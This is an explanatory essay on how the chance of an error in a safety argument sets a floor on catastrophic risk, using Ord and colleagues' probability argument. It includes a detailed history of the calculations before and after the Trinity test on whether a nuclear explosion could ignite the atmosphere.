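# How the chance of a flawed safety argument limits assurance before a dangerous test

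## How can the chance of a mistake limit what a safety argument assures?

A safety argument is the whole chain of theory, modelling and calculation used to show that a catastrophe will not happen, or is very unlikely to. Engineers rarely have to rely on one alone. They drive cars into walls, load sample beams until they snap and fly new aircraft with a small crew, then use the results to correct their calculations. A few tests can't be tried safely first. If the fear is that an explosion will set fire to the atmosphere, a trial run is as dangerous as the real thing, and there are no earlier attempts from which to estimate the risk. Those in charge have to decide whether to go ahead on the basis of the safety argument alone.

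Physicists have been in roughly this position several times. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, members of the Manhattan Project calculated whether the bomb's heat could start runaway fusion in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, described the episode to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In March 1954 American weapon designers exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. They had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites this as a failure of prediction in a hard science, by serious people who knew that the stakes were high. Around the time two particle colliders started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, physicists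 reviewed whether the collisions could destroy the Earth.

Ord and his two co-authors, all at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published their paper in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. Its central argument is short and uses only elementary probability.

### The formula and the floor

If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, so Ord and colleagues call it naive to accept the figure as it stands. The report's writers can allow for errors in parts of their argument, for example by proving the same point in two ways, but they cannot fully allow for an error in the argument as a whole, because that would require a further, higher-level argument.

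Write X for "the catastrophe occurs", A for "the safety argument is sound" and ¬A for "the safety argument is unsound". The report supplies P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe given a sound argument, or the *calculated risk*. What the reader needs is P(X), the total risk. The argument is either sound or unsound, and a catastrophe could happen in either case, so the total is a sum:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

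The probability of two things together equals the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying that rule to both parts of the sum gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

Neither product can be negative. Dropping the one that contains the calculated risk therefore leaves a lower bound:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The right-hand side, called the *floor*, is the chance of an *argument error* multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given such an error. An argument error is any flaw that makes the safety argument unsound. The calculated risk does not appear in the floor. *Assurance* is the confidence the evidence justifies that the catastrophe will not happen. It equals 1 − P(X), so it can never exceed one minus the floor.

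In Ord and colleagues' example, the reader finds the report's argument very solid and puts the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks a catastrophe is highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too. The total risk is then at least 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The report's calculated risk of one in a billion, multiplied by the 0.999 chance that the argument is sound, adds only 0.999 × 10⁻⁹. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be roughly a thousand to one that the argument had been flawed rather than sound.

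Both one-in-a-thousand figures are illustrations, and finding defensible values for them is a problem of its own. But the way the total responds to the calculated risk does not depend much on the choice. With the two error terms held where they are, it goes like this:

| Calculated risk, P(X\|A) | Total risk, P(X) | Share of the total that comes from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in a million | 0.1% |
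| 1 in a million | 2.0 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.001 in a million | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1.000 in a million | 100% |

Lowering the calculated risk meaningfully improves safety until that risk reaches about one in a million, but further reductions add almost nothing. Lowering it from one in a billion to zero would reduce the total risk by a tenth of one per cent, whereas halving either error term would cut the total nearly in half.

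The bottom row matters because safety reports sometimes conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017), a legal study of the LHC dispute, reports that CERN, which runs the collider, instructed its officials to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not very small. In the formula, that zero is a value of P(X|A), which assumes that everything in the argument is right. The total risk can still be above zero because the argument could be wrong.

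A flaw in a safety argument means only that nobody has yet shown the test to be safe, not that the test is dangerous. A commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a Schneier on Security blog post about the paper, imagined publishing a proof that no pink unicorn would ever impale him. Even if one paper in 10,000 is wrong, his chance of death by unicorn is not one in 10,000, because the formula multiplies the chance of a flaw by P(X|¬A), which for unicorns is close to zero. Without an estimate of P(X|¬A), the chance of a flaw gives only an upper limit on the risk. P(X|¬A) cannot exceed one, so the total risk cannot exceed P(X|A) + P(¬A). This is the sense in which Johnson writes that the chance of a flawed assessment mostly sets the "ceiling" on the risk of running the LHC. In the worked example, the ceiling is about one in a thousand and the floor is one in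 a million, and for a reader with no opinion about P(X|¬A), the total could lie anywhere between them.

The correction also matters only when the calculated risk is small and the stakes are large. If the calculated risk is 10%, doubt about the argument might move it to 10.001%, and nobody would act differently. Ord and colleagues say that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not deserve attention, but the same extra chance of a billion deaths does. The expected loss from that extra chance is a thousand lives.

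### Errors of theory, modelling and calculation

"The argument might be wrong" is too vague to work with, so Ord and colleagues break A into parts. An argument about a physical risk draws on background theory, uses it to build a model of the particular system, and calculates a result from the model. For the risk that an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity. The model is a set of positions, velocities and masses, plus decisions about what to leave out, such as the asteroid's internal structure or the pull of the other planets. The calculation gives a probability of impact.

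Let T stand for "the theories are adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculations are correct". "Adequate" is deliberately weaker than "true". Newtonian mechanics is false in the strict sense and entirely adequate for most engineering, though hopeless for the orbitals of electrons. What counts is whether a theory or model predicts the relevant features of the system as precisely as the question demands. The argument is sound if T, M and C all hold, and the laws of conditional probability give

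P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C|M,T)

Whether somebody has added up correctly does not depend on whether the equations were the right ones, so the paper treats C as independent of the rest, and the last factor becomes plain P(C):

P(A) = P(T) P(M|T) P(C)

The probability that the model is adequate is conditional on the theory being adequate, because a model built on inadequate theory is unlikely to be adequate. Treating the calculation as independent is a simplification, since a team in a hurry may well be careless with both its model and its arithmetic.

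If each of the three factors is 0.999, P(A) is about 0.997 and the chance of an argument error is about 0.3%, almost exactly the sum of the three doubts. Engineers use a similar rule when they write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as a railway signal or a flight computer is safe enough to use. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows them to treat the doubt in a claim as no worse than the sum of the doubts in the claims that support it, and notes that the result is often very conservative. Because P(A) is a product of probabilities, it cannot be larger than its smallest factor, so even a perfect check of the arithmetic does not reduce doubt about the theory.

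Risk analysts often divide their uncertainty into parameter uncertainty (which numbers to put into the equations) and model uncertainty (which equations to use). Ord and colleagues find this division too crude for the purpose because it leaves out flaws in the background theory that all the candidate models share, as well as mistakes that nobody has noticed. Analysts can express doubt about a parameter as a range and run the calculation across it, but they cannot do this for a mistake they don't know about.

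A Victorian calculation of the Earth's age shows how badly a range can mislead, and how hard it can be to tell which kind of error has occurred. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed that the Earth began as a uniformly hot solid and had since lost heat only by conduction. In such a body, the cool outer layer thickens with time, and the temperature rises less steeply with depth. The gradient near the surface is inversely proportional to the square root of the age, so the age can be calculated from the measured gradient. Kelvin's answer was between 24 million and 400 million years, according to *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007). The accepted figure is now about 4.5 billion.

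Kelvin's range honestly reflected his uncertainty about the gradient and about how well rock conducts heat, but the true age is more than ten times its upper end. With the best modern measurements, the same calculation gives a narrower range that is even further off, 24 million to 96 million years. The true age is nearly fifty times the upper end of that range.

Ord and colleagues are probably wrong to present Kelvin's mistake about the Earth's age as a theory error. Their reason, which many textbooks share, is that the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. But radioactive heat arises throughout a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick, and conduction can draw heat from only about the outermost 100 kilometres in 100 million years. Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation therefore hardly changes the age, according to American Scientist.

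Kelvin's result was wrong because he treated the Earth as rigid. John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, made this point publicly in 1895. If the deep interior flows, even very slowly, it carries heat upwards and keeps the gradient near the surface steep for far longer. With a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a well-stirred interior, the measured gradients fit any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Stevenson (2010), in *A broader picture of Rutherford’s geophysicists*, agrees that the primary error was neglecting every way heat leaves the Earth except conduction. Perry used only the physics of his time, so this was a modelling error. Kelvin's calculation was correct, as Perry had predicted when he told friends it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation".

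Kelvin's age for the Sun is a better example of a theory error. The only plausible source of sunlight then known was the gravitational energy released as the Sun formed, and Kelvin calculated that this could last no more than 100 million years. The Sun actually runs on nuclear fusion, which no critic in the 1860s could have known about, whereas a critic as sharp as Perry could find the fault in Kelvin's model of the Earth. Kelvin's ages for the Earth and the Sun also agreed, which must have strengthened his confidence, but both were far too low, for different reasons.

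Theory errors can also be smaller. Ord and colleagues include the belief, held for more than thirty years, that human cells contain 48 chromosomes rather than 46.

Calculation errors are more mundane but can be just as serious. In September 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite, as it arrived at Mars. During the nine-month journey, the spacecraft's thrusters fired at intervals to take up momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to a ground software file that recorded the effect of these firings in pound-seconds. The navigators, following the written specification, read the numbers as newton-seconds. Their trajectory calculations therefore underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45, and the thrusters fired 10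 to 14 times as often as they had expected.

The navigators aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars, and thought the spacecraft could survive at altitudes as low as 80 kilometres. Later calculations put the actual closest approach at 57 kilometres. The theory of gravity was correct, and finding the mistake required no new discovery. Since the spring, different methods of working out the spacecraft's position had disagreed, with one consistently placing it closer to Mars. The team had reported this informally and left it unresolved. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, the laboratory's director, spoke of an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The kinds of error are hard to separate here as well, since the board lists mismodelled velocity changes among the contributing causes.

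Some calculation errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme, which is a problem when the calculation concerns a first test. Ord and colleagues mention a standard search routine in the programming language Java that worked for nine years before anyone found a bug in it. The bug appeared only in searches of very large lists.

### Physical chance and justified confidence

People use "reducing the risk" to describe two kinds of preparation. A weapons laboratory that worries about too large an explosion can reduce the danger itself by building a smaller bomb or moving people further away. It can also leave the bomb as it is and study it for another year, which changes only what its staff know.

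In the atmospheric ignition and collider cases, most of the preparation was study. Whether a given bomb can ignite the air depends on nitrogen, heat and radiation, and calculation doesn't change the answer. Castle Bravo is a mixed case because its designers chose the bomb's materials and size, but once it was built, further study could not change its yield.

*The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) recounts an old dispute about Trinity that depends on this distinction. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe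 replied: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

That is correct as a statement about the air. If the physicists had exploded the same bomb a million times, they would never have seen ignition, and if the physics had been different, they would have seen it the first time. But a person who has to decide beforehand doesn't know which is the case. They have only the evidence and the argument, and the probability they need is the degree of confidence these justify. Bethe (1946) came close to granting this. He judged existing bombs safe "by enormous margins" against igniting air or water, but allowed that some scientists might see "a remote chance" that theoretical physics was false at some point in a way that would invalidate the prediction. In the notation above, that is a value of P(T) slightly below one.

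So when the question is one of fixed fact, a floor of one in a million describes how good the grounds for going ahead are, not the physical chance that the test will end the world. Among a million different kinds of test, each backed by an argument that seemed equally good, about a thousand of the arguments would turn out unsound and about one test would end in disaster, but nobody could say in advance which ones. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) take the same view of safety-critical computer systems in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They write that safety claims can rarely be asserted with certainty and that much of the doubt is epistemic, a matter of what people know.

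Further study of a fixed fact therefore protects people only if it reveals a danger and leads those responsible to cancel or change the test. If it reveals no danger, the test is exactly as safe as it was, but those responsible have better reason to believe it is safe.

### Could the extra doubt lower the estimate, and does the argument undermine itself?

A natural objection is that the chance of a mistake makes the risk estimate more uncertain than the report states, but gives no reason to raise the estimate. An error could have made the calculated risk too high as easily as too low.

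A rearrangement of the formula shows when the complaint succeeds:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Doubt about the argument raises the estimated risk if a catastrophe is more likely with an unsound argument than with a sound one, and lowers it if a catastrophe is less likely. If the calculated risk is 30%, doubt could raise or lower the estimate, and Ord and colleagues accept that the objection is right for arbitrary examples. But a calculated risk of one in a billion can hardly fall any further. Doubt would lower it only if the chance of catastrophe were under one in a billion even when the safety argument failed, and that claim would need a remarkably good argument of its own.

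Doubt about an argument pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, so it lowers very high ones as well as raising very low ones. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an imaginary election model that gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion. A sensible reader who knows nothing else will be much less sure. If there is one chance in a thousand that the model is broken, and the incumbent's chances would then be even, the incumbent's chance of losing is about one in 2,000.

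The complaint still has some force when a safety report gives an upper bound instead of a best estimate. Johnson points out that a bound of one in a billion means "no more than" one in a billion, so the real figure might be far smaller. If every assumption in the report was deliberately pessimistic, the published number may already exceed the total risk, including the floor. The inequality still holds, but the published number is then not strictly a calculated risk, and comparing it with the floor is not very informative.

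The other objection is that the argument applies to itself, since *Probing the Improbable* is also a chain of reasoning and may contain a mistake. The preprint has at least two small errors, which make this worry concrete but don't make the argument unsound. It calls the lost Mars Climate Orbiter the Mars Climate Observer, and its answer to the objection about symmetry has P(X|A) where it should have P(X|¬A).

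Ord and colleagues accept the objection and calculate what follows. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that their method is so flawed that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the running example the reader then gives 90% weight to the report's one in a billion and 10% weight to the corrected one in a million:

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

Giving the method a tenth of the weight produces an average of one in ten million, which is a tenth of the method's figure but still a hundred times the report's. The method's figure is so much larger that it dominates the average even at that weight. Someone 99% sure that the method was wrong would still get an average about eleven times the report's figure. To get within a factor of two, they would need to be about 99.9% sure, which is a lot of confidence to place in the claim that safety reports need no correction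 for error.

This defence is only as reliable as its one-in-a-million figure, which came from two guesses. Another commenter on Schneier on Security complained that both the chance of a flawed argument and the chance of disaster given a flaw are nearly impossible to determine. The authors say much the same about the second of these, P(X|¬A).

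## Could the first atomic bomb have ignited the atmosphere, and how sure could its makers be?

The first atomic bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere. But much of the evidence for this came after the Trinity test in July 1945, so the people who ran the test had a weaker case that it was safe.

Nuclear fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. It is rare on Earth because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they must collide very fast to fuse. In a gas, that requires an extremely high temperature. A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei, but it also briefly makes the air around it extremely hot. The fear was that nitrogen nuclei in this air would begin to fuse, that the energy released would heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and that the reaction would spread around the world.

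### From Berkeley to Trinity

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. They were considering a second kind of bomb, in which a fission explosion would ignite a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might ignite the air, since two nitrogen nuclei could turn into oxygen and carbon and release a lot of energy. Bethe told Horgan that the question "caused great excitement", and that Oppenheimer took it to his superior, Arthur Compton.

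Compton, who was on holiday at Otsego Lake in Michigan, was a leading authority on how very hot matter loses energy as radiation, which was half of the problem. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives July 1943. The earlier date fits the documents better. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) describes a memorandum by Oppenheimer on the Berkeley results, dated 20 August 1942, and a letter Compton wrote about them on 18 September.

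In that letter Compton asked for permission to show the fusion results to Enrico Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Samuel Allison, whom he thought more "practical" than the Berkeley theorists. His superiors refused at first, because it meant sharing the secret with foreign-born scientists, but later relented. In his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed at the lake that more experiments were needed to confirm that a runaway reaction in the air was impossible.

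Meanwhile, Bethe estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei could get through their mutual repulsion. Each carries seven units of charge, so they repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei at the same distance. He found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said he had never believed the idea and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

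At Los Alamos, Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, another member of the Berkeley group. Bethe considered Konopinski's calculations much better than his own and told Horgan that, before the test, the answer was already "absolutely clear". At Trinity, Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe took as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe worried instead that the initiator, which he had helped to design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, one of the chief administrators of the wartime bomb effort, first thought that the air had indeed ignited, because the flash lasted longer than he had expected.

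### What they had calculated by July 1945

The Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test, though popular accounts often treat it as the calculation that cleared the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on atmospheric ignition in 1943. LA-602 probably follows similar reasoning, but some of its margins may not have been worked out by 1945.

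Air can burn in this way only if fusion supplies energy faster than the hot air loses it. By July 1945, estimates of that loss had some experimental support. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* describes secret wartime experiments on an 8-million-volt accelerator at the University of Notre Dame, which bore out Compton's estimates of how quickly a fireball would lose energy through radiation.

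Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the experiments that Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted were only half done. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that, without those data, the physicists could not rule ignition out. Teller made a similar point in October 1945, when he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that in his opinion the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and so had a reason to make Trinity look riskier, but he was also describing a change in what people knew.

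Bethe had better grounds for confidence than the missing measurement suggests. The repulsion between charged nuclei was among the best-understood facts in nuclear physics. In 1938 Gamow and Teller had worked out how to calculate reaction rates in a hot gas, to explain how stars shine, and the same method worked for air. Bethe also told Horgan that deuterium, which fuses far more easily than nitrogen, proved very hard to ignite with an atomic bomb, even as a liquid. A bomb that can hardly ignite the best available fuel in dense form will not ignite air, which is much thinner. He did not say how much of this was clear by July 1945, and in 1942 the group had expected deuterium to ignite easily.

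### How the 1946 report works

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the two sides of the balance at every temperature the air might reach. When they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition easier.

They first considered which nuclei could fuel the reaction. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei are less stable than those of oxygen, carbon or the rare gases, so the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei was the most worrying. They also considered hydrogen, because an explosion over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, but concluded that its reactions with nitrogen could not add much energy.

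Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. The authors assumed that every reaction would produce a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 MeV. An MeV is a million electronvolts, while burning one carbon atom releases only a few electronvolts. If the two nuclei merged completely, they would release more energy, but that seldom happens, and much of the energy would leave as gamma rays, which would do little to heat the air nearby.

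Next they needed the cross section, which measures how likely two nuclei are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as the area of a target, in barns of 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. No measurement was available, so they used the physical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every collision within that area caused a reaction. One version of the calculation kept the cross section at 2 barns at all energies, while the other reduced it at low energies, where nuclei can get through their repulsion only by quantum tunnelling.

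From these figures they could calculate how fast fusion supplies energy, per nitrogen nucleus:

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, σ is the cross section and v is the relative speed of the two nuclei. The angle brackets indicate an average over all the speeds in a gas at that temperature, and the factor of one half accounts for each reaction using up two nuclei. With σ fixed at 2 barns, the gain is about 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond, where T is the temperature in MeV. Physicists often give very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus.

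The burning region loses energy through its electrons. Air this hot is a plasma, in which electrons have separated from their nuclei, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Cool air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the region.

The plasma's rate of radiation therefore depends on how hot its electrons are. The calculation used two temperatures, one for the nuclei and a much lower one for the electrons. An alpha particle shares its energy most readily with particles of similar mass, so the calculation assumed that all the energy of a reaction went first to the nuclei and passed only slowly to the much lighter electrons. It set the electron temperature at the point where electrons receive energy from the nuclei as fast as they radiate it away. Using a lower temperature for the electrons makes ignition easier, because they radiate less while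 the nuclei stay hot enough to fuse.

### The safety factor

The authors defined the safety factor as the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain. When the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out, but below 1 the reaction would sustain itself.

They found that the safety factor was above 1 at every temperature. At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times the gains. But as the nuclei get hotter, they overcome their repulsion more often, and the electrons' temperature falls further behind theirs. The safety factor therefore drops quickly, to a low of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. They called this the only "disquieting feature" of their result.

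The factor of 1.6, which people sometimes retell as a narrow escape, applies only to air at more than 100 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nuclear explosions heat the air to a few million degrees, more than ten thousand times cooler. The margin for the bomb that the United States was about to explode was therefore far larger than 1.6.

The X-rays may not escape. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Trinity's fireball was opaque in its first instants and held its heat in. LA-602 addresses this possibility. If radiation cannot leave a region, it builds up there, and filling a space with high-temperature radiation takes an enormous amount of energy, which grows as the fourth power of the temperature.

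A rough calculation shows that air falls far short of sustaining nitrogen fusion. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused, it would release about 6 × 10¹³ joules. If none of the resulting radiation escaped, the temperature would settle at about 17 million degrees. That is close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun, where nitrogen nuclei do not fuse with one another at a significant rate. The reaction would therefore die out even in air opaque enough to trap all the radiation, and any radiation that escaped would carry away more of the energy.

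This second argument depends only on the energy stored in nitrogen and the laws of heat radiation, both of which physicists knew well before 1945, and not on the unmeasured cross section. It therefore gives better grounds for confidence about Trinity than the factor of 1.6 does, although it doesn't cover the intermediate case in which only some of the radiation escapes.

### How much air a bomb would have to heat

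Even at a temperature where fusion releases energy almost as fast as the air loses it, a small pocket of hot air would not burn for long, because the alpha particles would escape with their energy. By the paper's estimate, an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres before giving up its energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius.

Such a sphere contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. To bring them to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium completely and put all the energy into the air. Trinity's yield of about 20 kilotons came from fissioning roughly one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than a million. The paper adds that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this kind of heating, which makes the shortfall at least a hundred times larger.

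The required energy depends strongly on the distance, because the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If the nitrogen turned into oxygen and carbon, as Teller originally suggested, these heavier fragments would stop within about 7 metres, and the sphere's volume would be some 500 times smaller. Even with perfect efficiency, a bomb would then need to fission about 3 tonnes of material. That is thousands of times more than Trinity fissioned, but it would release about as much energy as the largest hydrogen bomb ever exploded. The air's protection in this case therefore comes from the balance of energy gain and loss. The reaction releases only about three-fifths as much energy as the one that makes magnesium, so the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7.

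The authors had another reason to worry more about hydrogen bombs than fission bombs. Deuterium nuclei have a small charge and cause little radiation, so a deuterium bomb would waste less of its energy as X-rays and might heat the air more effectively. They concluded that a bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres to be dangerous.

Even then, they argued, another kind of cooling would stop the reaction. In a large ball of hot air, an X-ray is likely to hit an electron on its way out and, on average, take energy from it. This is a form of Compton scattering, and it cools the electrons faster than X-ray emission alone. The effect becomes stronger as the hot region grows, so making a bomb big enough to trap the alpha particles would also increase the cooling. They calculated that this cooling would stop a spreading wave of fusion over a distance that was small compared with the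 depth of the atmosphere.

### What pessimistic assumptions protect against

Exaggerating the danger at every doubtful step protects well against wrong numbers. If the true cross section is below 2 barns, or the average reaction releases less than 17.7 MeV, the real margin is wider than the calculated one. The physicists could therefore work without the correct values, as long as they knew that their own did not understate the danger.

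The policy works only if the chosen value is at that end. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so at the worst temperature a true value of 3.2 barns instead of 2 would have used up the whole factor of 1.6. Wartime physicists had just underestimated an unmeasured cross section by far more than that. Chadwick and Reed explain that in 1942 theory gave no reason to expect deuterium to react more readily with tritium, the heaviest form of hydrogen, than with itself. Measurements during the Manhattan Project showed that it reacts with tritium about a hundred times more readily, because of a resonance that nobody could have predicted.

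A surprise on that scale was much less likely for nitrogen. At the relevant energies, the quantum wavelength of a nitrogen nucleus is short compared with its size, so its physical size sets a reasonable upper limit on how often it can react. Wiescher calls Teller's estimate crude but "most likely" a reliable upper limit. But this reason for trusting the assumption is theoretical, and measuring the cross section would have been better.

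Choosing pessimistic values guards against modelling errors that amount to a bad value for a quantity already in the equations. It does not help if the list of reactions is incomplete, which is how the Castle Bravo prediction failed eight years later, or if the background theory is wrong, or if somebody makes an algebra mistake. In some places it is not obvious which assumption is the pessimistic one. A longer path for the alpha particles means that a bomb must heat more air, so the cautious assumption is a short path, and the authors had to treat the 7-metre case separately.

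At the end of their report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged that their proof that the burning would die out applied only to a simple, flat wave of fusion moving through the air, and that they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but wrote that "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations" made further work highly desirable. In their abstract, however, they described a chain reaction in air as impossible.

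They also admitted, though retellings tend to omit it, that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might still be a worldwide catastrophe, through ground shock and radioactive contamination. Burning all the nitrogen within 300 metres would release more than a million megatons. An argument that the fire cannot spread around the Earth does not by itself rule out a disaster of this size, so the assurance it gives depends partly on which catastrophe one is considering.

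In the Manhattan Project's official technical history, written in 1947, David Hawkins was less guarded. He wrote that "science and common sense" assured the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere. He allowed that a philosophical possibility of destroying the Earth remained, but took reassurance from the fact that matter in the universe seemed generally stable. Most people believed, he wrote, that novae and supernovae drew their energy from gravity, not from nuclear reactions. That belief was partly wrong, because novae and one major class of supernova are runaway fusion explosions. These happen on or inside dense, dead stars, under conditions completely unlike those in air, so the mistake did not weaken the case about nitrogen, but it shows how easily a false belief can enter a sound argument as extra support.

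In March 1946, before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe. Bridgman, who was about to win a Nobel Prize for work on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen "when we push far into new territory", and thought the case for running even a slight risk of catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bethe's public reassurance about air and water appeared the same month.

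The ocean was a harder case in one respect, because water is about a thousand times as dense as air. The admiral in command of the tests publicly promised that the bomb would not start a chain reaction in the water. He was right. Wiescher explains that the reaction between hydrogen and oxygen nuclei is extremely rare and releases little energy.

### The Oak Ridge measurement and the hydrogen bomb

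The missing cross section came from Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb. This weapon would be perhaps a thousand times as powerful as Trinity, which made the 1946 request for experiments more urgent. That August the young physicist Alexander Zucker arrived at Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant, which had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. According to a short history from Y-12, he built a source of nitrogen ions and then a 63-inch cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, to speed them up. The cyclotron fitted inside the magnet of an old uranium separator.

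The machine began operating in 1952. Zucker and Harry Reynolds measured the cross section and found it too small for atmospheric ignition to be a credible threat.

Accounts of this result seem to conflict. Wiescher writes that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimates, but Wiescher and Langanke write that the measured fusion probability was smaller than the one Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Both can be true if Teller's 2 barns was an upper limit, because the experiment would then have confirmed the conclusion while showing that the assumed cross section was too high. Later measurements suggest that the cross section never exceeds about 1 barn. Reducing it from 2 barns to 1 doubles the safety factor, so the lowest value is above 3 even before Compton scattering adds to it.

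The accounts also differ on what the experimenters knew. In the Y-12 history, Zucker took on a momentous question about the fate of the atmosphere. But according to Wiescher and Langanke, he recalled that for security reasons nobody told him or his colleagues directly why the data mattered. If so, the secrecy had one advantage, because experimenters who don't know which result would be reassuring have little reason to favour it.

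Until 1952, the safety argument relied on a theoretical limit for its most important number. The measurement that year, seven years after Trinity, replaced that limit with an observation. Zucker and his colleagues spent about two years on the work, using a machine built for the purpose. Nobody had to wait for a new discovery, as Kelvin's critics did over the source of sunlight, but the wartime project had not judged the question worth the effort.

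Meanwhile, bombs became more powerful. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Mike, destroyed a Pacific island in 1952 with a fireball three miles across. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke take this as experimental proof that even such a bomb does not create the conditions for ignition. Such proof comes too late to inform the decision to hold the test that provides it, but it can inform decisions about later tests that are no more extreme.

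### Where "three in a million" came from

The calculations described so far compare energies and do not produce a probability. Yet the number most often attached to the episode is a probability of three in a million, which comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 article about Compton.

The article appeared in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage Yiu reproduces, the figure is only Compton's limit. Buck did not give the calculated figure, which she called "slightly less", or say who worked it out or how.

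There are good reasons to doubt that anyone calculated a chance of three in a million. A calculation in which losses exceed gains at every temperature implies that the chance is zero, unless the calculation is flawed, in which case it gives no estimate. To get three in a million, somebody would have had to judge how likely the physics was to be wrong, and the known reports show no sign that anyone tried. Compton was also a poor witness to the calculations. Bethe told Horgan that Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that this was why Compton remained afraid.

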